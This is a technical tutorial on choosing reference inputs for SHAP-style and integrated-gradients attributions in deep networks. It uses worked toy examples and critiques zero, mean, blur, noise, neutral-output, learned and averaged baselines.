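# Choosing reference inputs and baselines for SHAP-style attribution in deep networks

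## What SHAP-style attribution measures and why it needs a reference input

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, it returns a signed number for each input feature. For example, it can show how many points age and blood pressure each add to or subtract from a mortality score, or how much each pixel of a photograph contributes to an image model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP as a common framework for six existing explanation methods. Many variants have followed, and "SHAP-style attribution" here covers those that divide up a model's output using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

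Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction. The explicand is the input whose prediction the user wants to explain. In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, feature i adds βᵢxᵢ to the output. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that using βᵢxᵢ as the attribution implicitly compares the feature's value with zero.

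If a linear model's features are credited with coefficient times value, βᵢxᵢ, the credit depends on where each feature's scale puts zero. Suppose the output rises by 1 for every degree Celsius, and the temperature is 20°C. The credit for temperature is 20. If we convert the input to Fahrenheit and adjust the coefficient and intercept so that every prediction stays the same, the credit becomes 68 × 5/9, or about 38. Using βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) instead, where rᵢ is a temperature to compare against, removes the discrepancy. Against 15°C, the credit is 5 in either unit. The vector r of such comparison values is called a reference input, or baseline.

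This is enough for a linear model. In a deep network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so attribution must also divide the features' joint effect among them. The Shapley value is a rule for doing so.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Chen and Covert's illustration is a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Given the profit for every possible group of employees, the rule assigns employee i

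$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here N is the set of all d players, S runs over every group that leaves i out, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of players in S. The value function v(S) gives the profit when exactly the members of S are at work. The square bracket is the extra profit when i joins S, known as i's marginal contribution. The fraction in front is a weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains this weight as the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if the players arrive in a random order. With three players, the empty group has weight 1/3, each single colleague 1/6, and the pair of colleagues 1/3. So φᵢ is the average amount by which the profit rises when i arrives.

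The rule owes its standing to a uniqueness theorem. Only one way of dividing the proceeds satisfies four conditions at once:

- The shares add up to the whole (efficiency).
- Interchangeable players get equal shares (symmetry).
- A player who never changes the profit gets nothing (the dummy condition).
- The shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game (linearity).

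Exact attribution takes a lot of computation because there are 2^d groups of features, over a million for twenty features, so software for real networks has to approximate. This section uses only cases small enough to compute exactly.

### What replaces an absent feature

To apply the rule to a prediction, we treat the features as the players and the model's output as the profit. Then v(S) should be the output when the model is given only the features in S. But a neural network needs all d features as input, so this output is undefined when some are missing. One solution is to train a separate model on every subset of the features, as some early work on linear regression did. This requires training 2^d models, and the result hardly explains the user's original network.

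SHAP-style methods keep a single network and fill in values for the missing features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe this step as a "lift" of the model from a function of complete inputs to a function of subsets. Three ways of filling in the values matter here. In what follows, x is the explicand and S̄ is the set of features outside the subset S.

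The **single-baseline** value function takes the missing values from one reference input r:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S}).$$

The vector in the bracket is a mixed input, with some features from the explicand and the rest from the reference.

The **interventional** value function, also called marginal, draws a random reference R from a background distribution D and takes the expected output:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\,R_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

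Interventional SHAP draws replacement values for the removed features without regard to the values of the features that stay. "Interventional" refers to changing the numbers that enter the model and does not imply an intervention on the patient or borrower they describe.

The **conditional** value function, also called observational, uses only the draws that agree with the explicand on the features in S:

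$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\bigl[f(R)\mid R_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The last two are the same if the features are statistically independent. When features are correlated, the two differ, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. This disagreement is related to the problem of unrealistic mixed inputs.

The original SHAP paper introduces all three versions within a few lines. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they simplified it in two steps. Assuming independent features gives the interventional version, and also assuming a linear model leaves a single reference at the average input. Someone who computes "SHAP values" may therefore be computing any of the three.

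The uniqueness theorem singles out one division once the value function v is fixed, but it doesn't determine v, so it can't justify a particular reference. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) write in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the variants give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless." That is a little strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the same v. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) treat Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of representing absent features, and compare eight of them.

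Efficiency shows where the reference enters the sum. In any order of arrival the marginal contributions form a chain from v(∅), with nobody present, up to v(N), with everybody present, and the steps in between cancel. For a model, v(N) is the output at the explicand, f(x), whichever way the gaps are filled. Only the starting point varies:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-f(r)$$

for a single reference, and f(x) − E[f(R)] for the interventional and conditional versions. Since exact Shapley values meet this condition for every possible reference, a set of attributions that adds up correctly is no evidence that the reference was a sensible one.

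### One network, three references

Take the smallest network with a nonlinearity in it, a single unit with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2).

The explicand is (1, 1), where the output is max(0, 2 + 1 − 2) = 1. If the references are made of zeros and ones, the only other outputs the calculation needs are max(0, −2) = 0 at (0, 0), max(0, 0) = 0 at (1, 0) and max(0, −1) = 0 at (0, 1).

With two features the Shapley formula has two terms, each with weight 1/2:

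φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})],

and the same for φ₂ with the indices exchanged.

When the reference is (0, 0), the mixed input with no feature present is (0, 0), so v(∅) = 0. With only the first feature present it is (1, 0), so v({1}) = 0. With only the second it is (0, 1), so v({2}) = 0. With both it is (1, 1), so v({1,2}) = 1. The first feature's attribution is therefore φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, and the same calculation gives φ₂ = 0.5.

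With **reference (1, 0)**, the first feature is 1 whether it comes from the explicand or from the reference. So v(∅) and v({1}) are both f(1, 0) = 0, while v({2}) and v({1,2}) are both f(1, 1) = 1. Then φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.

With **reference (0, 1)**, the roles are reversed. Both v(∅) and v({2}) equal f(0, 1) = 0, while v({1}) and v({1,2}) equal 1. Then φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

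| Reference | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network, the explicand and the prediction are the same in every row. So is the amount to divide, because f is 0 at all three references and the credits must sum to 1 each time. Only the comparison moves, and it is enough to shift all of the credit from one feature to the other. None of this is approximation error either, since every figure in the table is exact. (DeepExplainer's Rescale rule is a shortcut to values like these and can miss them, which is a separate problem.)

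The credits do not reflect the weights 2 and 1. For these references, the Shapley value depends only on the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the network behaves exactly like a logical AND, or like the product x₁x₂. Sarpong and Commey use that product as their running example and find the same shift with integrated gradients, a different attribution method, so the dependence on the reference is not specific to the Shapley formula. Integrated gradients sums gradients along a straight line from the reference to the explicand. It gives (1/2, 1/2) with the reference (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the reference (1, 0).

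The same four corners show what happens when a population takes the place of a single reference. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a removals firm whose model recommends an applicant only if he is male (x₁ = 1) and a good lifter (x₂ = 1), which is again an AND. In their population 10% of applicants are (0, 0), 40% are (1, 0) and 50% are (1, 1). For an applicant at (1, 1) the two distributional value functions come out as follows:

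| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ (male) | φ₂ (lifter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The interventional v({2}), for instance, fixes lifting at 1 and draws sex from the whole population, which is 90% male. The conditional v({2}) uses only the good lifters, who are all men here, so it equals 1. The credits now sum to 0.5 because half of this population would get a recommendation anyway. Being male gets almost none of the credit in either row, although the model rejects every woman. Nearly everyone in the comparison is male, so being male does little to distinguish this applicant. A reader who took 0.05 as a measure of how much the model relies on sex would badly underestimate it.

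### Why this output rather than that one

Merrick and Taly conclude that attributions are contrastive explanations. They explain a prediction in contrast to other predictions, and the reference determines which ones. Each row of the first table therefore answers a different question. If the question is why the output is 1 rather than the 0 that the network gives with both inputs off, both inputs had to change, so they share the credit. If the question is why the output is 1 rather than the 0 at (1, 0), the first input was already on, so the second made the difference. All three answers in the table are correct, and they do not contradict one another.

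Merrick and Taly draw on work in cognitive psychology on how people explain surprising events by comparing them with a normal one. In their example, software gives an essay a B+. A student who asks why probably wants to know how the essay differs from those that received an A−, and comparing it with all submissions would answer a different question.

They also try the idea on a loan-default model that gives a high-income borrower a score of 0.28 and rejects the application. When the reference is all applications, whose average score is 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00. When the reference is only accepted applications, whose average is 0.05, the same features get 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These changes are small, and the number of recently opened accounts has the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and then 0.11. But only the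 first comparison would suggest that credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection. The total to explain, which is the borrower's score minus the reference average, also rises from 0.14 to 0.23. This could not happen in the two-input network because its output was 0 at every reference.

Chen and Covert allow that one might look for a neutral, uninformative baseline but warn that it may not exist. In the two-input network, (0, 0) looks like the natural choice and the even split it produces looks fair, but the network treats 0 like any other value, and nothing in the function marks it as "absent". The problem is worse for models that predict a quantity. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a classifier's classes and decision boundary give an explanation some context, whereas a temperature forecast has neither. They class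 SHAP among the methods whose attributions depend on a baseline that the user picks.

### Features that match the reference

In a single-baseline attribution, for any model, a feature gets zero credit if its value in the explicand equals its value in the reference. If xᵢ = rᵢ, the mixed input is the same whether feature i counts as present or absent, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S and each marginal contribution is zero. Lundberg and Lee call a version of this property missingness.

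A feature that matches its reference value gets zero attribution, even if the model depends on it. This differs from the dummy condition applied to the model, which gives zero to a feature the model never uses. In the network above, the first input has the larger weight, and switching it off changes the output from 1 to 0, but it still gets no credit when the reference is (1, 0).

Chen and Covert give an example in which a feature gets zero credit only because of how it is coded. They explain a linear model's prediction for a man, using height, weight and gender as features and an all-zeros reference. If men are coded as 0, gender matches the reference and gets a credit of 0. If men are coded as 1, and the coefficients are adjusted to keep the model equivalent, gender gets −10. An auditor looking for discrimination would get opposite impressions of the same model from the two codings.

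This property is also useful when an explanation should cover only features that a person can change. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to do about it. Attributing the refusal to the applicant's age would not help. If the reference matches the applicant on age and every other feature the applicant cannot change, all of the credit goes to the remaining features, such as a missing high-school diploma. The drawback, as Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge, is that somebody has to choose the reference, and readers have to keep that choice in mind.

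## Single reference inputs and what each one assumes

Common reference inputs include a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a blurred copy of the input being explained, and random noise. Each replaces a missing feature with a different value, so each leaves different features without credit. Much of the evidence about them comes from image classifiers and the integrated gradients method.

### Integrated gradients

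For an explicand x and a reference r, integrated gradients gives feature i the credit

$$\phi_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input r + α(x − r) moves in a straight line from the reference r to the explicand x. With a black reference, a photograph fades in from black. The gradient at each point is the rate at which the output changes with feature i. The integral averages these gradients, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change from r to x.

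Using only the gradient at the explicand would take less computation, but that gradient can be close to zero for a feature that the network depends on. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plot the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, along such a line. The score for the correct class rises quickly while the picture is still dim and barely changes by full brightness, so only the early part of the line shows which pixels raised the score. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points (500 in their case) approximates the integral. A user can check the sum by testing whether the credits add up to f(x) − f(r).

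Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same total differently. An example is the two-input network from the previous section, max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2), with explicand (1, 1) and reference (0, 0). The output stays at 0 for the first two-thirds of the straight path from the reference to the explicand. Over the last third the gradients are 2 and 1, so integrated gradients assigns credits of 2/3 and 1/3, whereas the Shapley value assigns 1/2 each. With reference (1, 0), both methods assign 0 and 1. A feature that matches its reference gets no credit under either method, so evidence about which features a reference leaves out applies to both, though evidence about the exact amounts may not.

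The standard references are easy to compare on a toy detector that takes a strip of five pixels and computes 3 − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ from their brightness. The input is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, a black bar on a white background. The detector scores this input 3 and an all-white strip 0. Because the detector is linear, the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree, and each bar pixel's credit equals the reference's brightness at that pixel.

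| Reference | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey, standing in for the data mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blurred copy (three-pixel moving average) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One draw of random noise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Farthest image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The detector responds only to darkness, yet a black reference leaves no credit to distribute. A blurred reference assigns credit to the edges of the bar but not its middle. A noise reference assigns credit to all three pixels, but in meaningless proportions.

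### Zeros and black images

An all-zeros reference uses 0 to represent absence, but for many measurements 0 already has a meaning. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, the model reports a high risk, but attribution against an all-zeros reference assigns none of that risk to blood sugar. The explanation for an ordinary patient is also odd, because a healthy reading would look strongly protective compared with a fatal one.

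Whatever constant colour the user picks for a reference image, pixels of that colour get no credit, even when they make up the object. For example, when Sturmfels and colleagues used a black reference to explain a correctly classified photograph of a killer whale, the method did not highlight the black parts of the animal.

Blank areas of an image can help identify it, as the empty centre of a handwritten 0 helps distinguish it from other digits. Chen and colleagues note that their explanations credit the centre only because they compare the digit with a set of other images. If the reference were a blank image in the background colour, it would match the centre, which would then receive no credit.

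Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Their convolutional network reached 75.56% accuracy on the test set. They explained its predictions for images of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich using Deep SHAP, which passes differences from a reference backward through the network to approximate Shapley values. One run used a single black image as the reference, and the other used 1,000 random training images and averaged the results. They then sorted the pixels of each explained image into ten bins by brightness and added up the absolute credit in each bin. Dark pixels were common, but they got little credit with the black reference and a large share with the training images. The same bias appeared with integrated gradients and with IME, a sampling method for Shapley values.

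The direction of this result was certain in advance, because a fully black pixel gets exactly zero credit against a black reference. The study shows that the effect is easy to see in a trained network, at least on three images. But it changed two things at once, using more references and replacing black with other images. Using one ordinary photograph as the reference would probably have given credit to many of the dark pixels too, except where it happened to match the explicand. Whether the effect is a "bias", as Chen and colleagues call it, depends on the question. Attributions against a black reference explain reasonably well why the picture scores higher than a black square, but they are misleading when read as a map of everything the network uses.

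"All zeros" can also mean two different inputs, depending on the preprocessing. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection. In the raw variables, all zeros is a state the system never reaches. After standardisation, which subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, all zeros is the average state. Likewise, if the software standardises images before they reach the network, a tensor of zeros is an average colour, and black has negative values. Readers can't tell which input a paper means by "a zero baseline" unless it also describes the preprocessing.

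Some methods implicitly use a zero reference. A common shortcut multiplies each input value by its gradient. Cui and Fan (2026) show in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that this is integrated gradients with a single step and an all-zeros reference.

### The data mean

Using the mean as the reference treats an absent feature as if it had its average value. Features close to their average get little credit, which Higgs and colleagues think is right because near-average conditions provide little information for a forecast. The model may still use a feature that gets little credit, since low credit here means only that the feature's value is typical.

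The mean input may not match any real case. If 40% of applicants are married, the mean applicant has a value of 0.4 for "married", and the mean of many photographs is a grey or brown blur. Higgs and colleagues warn that a mean state that never occurs may be a problem for models trained on realistic states. For weather, they suggest meaningful alternatives, including the climatological average for the day, a reference forecast, or another member of the same forecast ensemble.

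A nonlinear network's output at the mean input generally differs from its mean output over the population, so the mean input can't replace the whole population as a way to save computation.

### Blur and noise

A blurred copy keeps the rough layout of the picture and removes the fine detail. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, and they find it attractive because people readily accept a blurred picture as one with information missing. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth regions such as a clear sky or the flank of a whale get little credit, and edges and texture get most of it, as in the five-pixel strip. The width of the blur must also be chosen. A narrow blur leaves a reference almost identical to the explicand, with little left to explain, while a very wide one approaches a single flat colour and brings back the problem of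 constant references.

Uniform noise replaces each pixel with a random value from the valid range, so it does not systematically leave out any colour. But some random values will be close to the pixels they replace, and those pixels get almost no credit, so the attribution map has speckles that change with every draw. Averaging over many draws can reduce the speckles, but it uses more than one reference.

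One version of the Gaussian noise reference, used by Sturmfels and colleagues, is centred on the explicand, so it adds random noise to the original image. When the variance is low, the object is still plainly visible, which makes the reference an odd way to represent absence. As the variance grows, with values restricted to the valid range, the reference approaches uniform noise.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, instead give their Gaussian noise the mean and variance of the training data. Their network classifies two-second, 19-channel recordings of scalp voltages (electroencephalography, or EEG) from 140 people, half of whom have major depressive disorder. It classified an average of 91.4% of people correctly across five train-test splits. Šarčević and Frid applied integrated gradients with this noise and with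 an all-zeros reference, then ranked the channels by credit. They report consistently high values of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orderings, and fairly stable lists of the top one, three and five channels. They conclude that the dominant patterns are reasonably stable when the reference changes.

I would not expect that stability to carry over to images, where black lies at the very edge of the range.

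They standardised each channel, so their all-zeros input is the training mean, which is also the mean of the noise. Their filter removes any constant voltage, so this mean is close to a flat line. Zero, average and silence are therefore nearly the same input here, and the two references differ only in the noise's random fluctuation. The ranking also averages absolute credit over time points, segments and people, which smooths away most differences between individual explanations. It is unclear what the second reference was, because the methods section describes Gaussian noise but the results section refers to "subject-specific local baselines".

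The study also ran Deep SHAP with 40 random training segments as the reference. Its channel rankings had a tau of 0.36 to 0.44 with those of the other methods, much lower than the 0.93 between integrated gradients and another gradient-based method. Both the attribution method and the reference changed in that comparison, so it doesn't show which caused the disagreement.

### The farthest image

Sturmfels and colleagues also try a reference that differs from the explicand in every colour value. They use the valid image with the largest total difference in pixel values from the explicand, which moves each colour value to the farther end of its range. On a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 200 becomes 0 and a value of 50 becomes 255. Every value changes by at least half the range, so no colour is left out of the attribution because it matches the reference.

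They acknowledge that the reference contains a lot of information about the original. It is a harsh negative of the picture, and anyone could recognise the object in it. This choice defines "absent" as "as different as possible", which is not the same as a lack of information. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) object that a reference so closely tied to the data makes the explanations incoherent.

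A reference that sets each pixel to the value farthest from its own can give opposite credit to mid-grey pixels that no viewer could tell apart. Suppose a linear model gives two neighbouring pixels the same positive weight w, and their values are 127 and 128. Their reference values are 255 and 0, so the first pixel gets a credit of −128w and the second gets +128w.

### A neutral output

All these references are based on an idea of what a blank input looks like. According to Cui and Fan, the original paper on integrated gradients required the reference to convey a complete absence of signal and to have a network score near zero. An input that meets one condition may not meet the other. Some later proposals keep only one of the conditions, and others replace both.

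Izzo and colleagues call an output value α neutral if the user makes one decision above it and another below it. For a bank that approves loans when a creditworthiness score exceeds 0.5, α is 0.5. The reference should be an input at which the network outputs α, so that the credits add up to how far the applicant's score is above or below the threshold.

Many inputs have that output. For a single-layer network, Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by moving all the features together from the values that lower the output most to the values that raise it most. At position p between 0 and 1, each feature with a positive weight is set to quantile p of its distribution, and each feature with a negative weight to quantile 1 − p. If income has a positive weight and debt a negative one, then at p = 0.3 income is at its 30th percentile and debt at its 70th. The output rises continuously from its minimum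 at p = 0 to its maximum at p = 1, so it equals α at some p in between. The program increases p in small steps until the output is close enough to α. The proof assumes continuous, monotonic activation functions and features with continuous distributions, which rules out binary features.

Hidden layers make this much harder. Izzo and colleagues copy each unit once for every unit it feeds, which turns the network into a tree of single-layer pieces. They then search backward from the output to find one reference for each copy of a first-layer unit. Two hidden layers of 100 units and one output give 10,000 references, and a third such layer makes it a million. The method uses all of them at once, each with its own piece of the network. None of them necessarily brings the original network's output to α, so the method doesn't provide a single neutral input.

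It is also doubtful that a threshold represents missing information. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model with no information about an applicant should predict a 10% risk, and it would need strong evidence of risk to predict 50%. The threshold is still a sensible reference for explaining why the bank refused a loan. A weakness of the quantile rule is that it treats each feature separately, so it may combine a high income with a small mortgage even if few people have both.

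Izzo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on credit-card defaults. Only their neutral reference made the absolute log-odds fall steadily to zero as they removed features. It reaches zero by construction, because the reference is at the 0.5 threshold, where the log-odds are zero. After retraining, random training references did better on the synthetic data, and the neutral reference did better on the credit-card data.

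### Learned reference values

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look for absence in the function that the network computes. They rewrite the output as a sum of AND patterns, each of which contributes only when all its features are present. The effect of pattern S is

$$U_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S').$$

For two features, the effect of their joint pattern is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), the part of the output that appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits each pattern's effect equally among its members. Ren and colleagues define the best reference as the one that leaves the fewest patterns with a noticeable effect.

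They reason that a poor reference removes a feature only partly. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If blurring the forehead leaves some of it visible, part of the head's effect survives, and the calculation wrongly counts it as a separate pattern of eyes and beak. Black patches can instead add a feature, because several in a row may form a line that the network responds to.

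Their worked example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the explicand (3, 4), where the output is w. With the reference (2, 3), replacing either feature makes the output zero, so there is one pattern and each feature gets w/2. With the reference (1, 1), the outputs are v(∅) = 2w, v({p}) = −2w, v({q}) = −w and v({p,q}) = w. That gives four patterns, with effects 2w, −4w, −3w and 6w, so p gets −4w + 3w = −w and q gets −3w + 3w = 0.

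The credits in the second pair are the exact Shapley values for a different question, namely why the output is w rather than 2w, its value at (1, 1). Ren and colleagues call these credits incorrect, which requires assuming that the simplest description of a function is the true one. They appeal to Occam's razor to support this assumption. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer a description, but it does not establish what it means for a borrower's income to be absent.

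Counting every pattern takes exponential time, so Ren and colleagues use a shortcut. A wrong reference tends to break one large pattern into many small ones, so they adjust the reference values by gradient descent to shrink the effects that appear when few features are present. Starting from zeros or from means led to similar values for all but a few features. The learned values need not look like blank inputs. For example, in the term sigmoid(3x₁x₂ − 3x₃ − 1.5) with inputs of 0 or 1, the right absent value for x₃ by their criterion is 1, because x₃ = 1 keeps the term below 0.2 whatever the other inputs are.

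On synthetic functions, the method recovered about 98% of the reference values that Ren and colleagues regard as correct. Since the same criterion defines those values, this tests whether the search can find them, not whether the criterion is right. Ren and colleagues also compared the stock references by how much pattern strength they leave behind or add, which is more useful. On 20 images of handwritten digits, the mean did better than blur, and zero did worst. On 20 CIFAR-10 images the order reversed, with zero best and the mean worst. So even someone who accepts the criterion can't use it to choose one stock reference for every dataset. As further evidence for their method, Ren and colleagues report that it ranked occupation above marital status in an income model, in line with "our life experience". This is weak support, since the network may have learned something else.

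### The input alone

Cui and Fan reject any condition on the network's output for the reference input. Their main example is DETR, an object detector that returns box coordinates as well as a class score. Given a black image, DETR still returns nonzero coordinates and a nonzero score. They argue that finding an input to match a chosen output is almost impossible in a deep network, and that the near-zero condition looked workable only because classifiers squeeze most class probabilities towards zero. They fix the reference input first and accept whatever output the network gives for it. Integrated gradients then divides the difference between that output and the output for the actual input among the input features.

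The network's output at the reference matters even when it is hard to find a reference that gives a chosen output. The exponential running time of the threshold search supports the claim that this is impractical for large detectors. But a user can still run a candidate reference through the network and look at the score. If a black image scores 0.70 for "whale" and the photograph scores 0.75, the explanation covers only the 0.05 difference, and the user should know that before reading the map.

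Cui and Fan prefer an all-zeros image because they say people and models both understand pictures through pixel values, which start from 0. But a pixel value of 0 doesn't imply an absence of content, since a black pixel may be part of a whale. They do allow any image as the reference, provided that the user describes the result as a difference between two inputs. That condition is sound, but it doesn't help the user choose a reference. Neither does their proposed test of explanations, which measures how closely the credits add up to the difference in output, because accurate credits pass it for every reference.

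The proposals also differ on the two-input network. Suppose both features are uniform between 0 and 1 and the user's threshold is an output of 0.5. The quantile rule sets both features to p, and solving 3p − 2 = 0.5 gives p = 5/6. Among references made of zeros and ones, (0, 0) leaves the fewest patterns across the four possible inputs, with one in total compared with three for (1, 0) or (0, 1). The preferred form of the input-only rule also picks (0, 0). Now suppose we recode the first feature as 1 − x₁ and adjust the network so that every prediction stays the same.

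| Rule | Reference (original coding) | Shapley credits | Credits after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the threshold | (5/6, 5/6) | 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/6 |
| Fewest patterns | (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| All zeros | (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

The first two rules give the same reference state under either coding. The all-zeros rule keeps the reference value at 0 even when the coding changes what 0 stands for, so the first feature loses its credit, as gender did when men were coded as 0. This is a serious objection for tabular data, but it matters less for photographs, provided that everyone uses a zero pixel to mean the same thing.

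## Averaging over a set of reference inputs

With a single reference, any feature whose value matches the reference gets zero attribution. Averaging attributions computed separately against many references reduces this problem. If each attribution is an exact Shapley value, the average is exactly the interventional Shapley value for that set of references.

### The decomposition

Take a background set B of n reference inputs, each with weight 1/n, and write φᵢ(x; r) for feature i's single-baseline Shapley value against the reference r. Then

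$$\phi_i(x;B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r\in B}\phi_i(x;r).$$

The proof exchanges two averages. The Shapley value averages marginal contributions over groups S, with weights that we can call w(S). The interventional value function averages outputs over references: v_B(S) is the mean of v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄) over all r in B. Putting the second average inside the first gives

$$\phi_i(x;B)=\sum_{S}w(S)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r\in B}\bigl[v_r(S\cup\{i\})-v_r(S)\bigr]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r\in B}\sum_{S}w(S)\bigl[v_r(S\cup\{i\})-v_r(S)\bigr].$$

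Both sums are finite, so their order doesn't matter, and the inner sum on the right is φᵢ(x; r). If the background distribution has infinitely many possible inputs, an expectation replaces the average over B, and the argument still works as long as the expected outputs exist. The attributions for each reference r sum to f(x) − f(r), so the averaged attributions sum to f(x) minus the mean output over B.

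We can check this on the removals firm from the first section. Its population is 10% (0, 0), 40% (1, 0) and 50% (1, 1), and the applicant is (1, 1). The credits against those three references are (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Weighting them by population share gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for being male and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 for lifting. These match the interventional values in the earlier table.

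The conditional values for the same applicant, 0.028 and 0.472, are not this average, because the weight on each reference changes with S. When S contains only lifting, the conditional value function averages over just the good lifters, and when S is empty it averages over everybody. We therefore can't move the average over references outside the sum over S.

Merrick and Taly published the decomposition in 2019. Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved it the same year in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, while revising Deep SHAP. Their theorem is easy to misread because it refers to "the true SHAP values" and its proof starts from the conditional expectations that originally defined those values. The second line of the proof replaces those expectations with interventional ones. The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues states the result for interventional values. It also credits Merrick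 and Taly with an analogous result for the conditional version, although Merrick and Taly say that the conditional version does not fit their formulation.

### Averaging the inputs first

Averaging the references first and computing one attribution against the result would take less computation than computing one for each reference. Lundberg and Lee described Deep SHAP this way in 2017. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal values at the explicand with those at one reference, and they took that reference to be the average input. They had already interpreted DeepLIFT's reference this way in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They acknowledge in the 2017 paper that using the average input requires independent features and a linear network.

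The two-input network max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2), with explicand (1, 1) and the four corners as the background set, shows the error introduced by the linearity assumption. Three of the single-baseline attributions are already familiar. The fourth reference is the explicand itself, so it gives both inputs an attribution of zero.

| Reference | φ₁ | φ₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
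| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four attributions | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Mean input (0.5, 0.5) as the only reference | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

For the last row, the network outputs 0 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.5 at (1, 0.5), 0 at (0.5, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). So φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.75 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The totals differ because the average output over the corners is 0.25, while the output at the average corner is 0. The split differs because the mean input makes the calculation evaluate the network at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If the features are binary, no real case looks like either of those. Two other functions that match this network at all four corners show how much this matters:

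| Function | Credits averaged over the corners | Credits against the mean input |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.375 |

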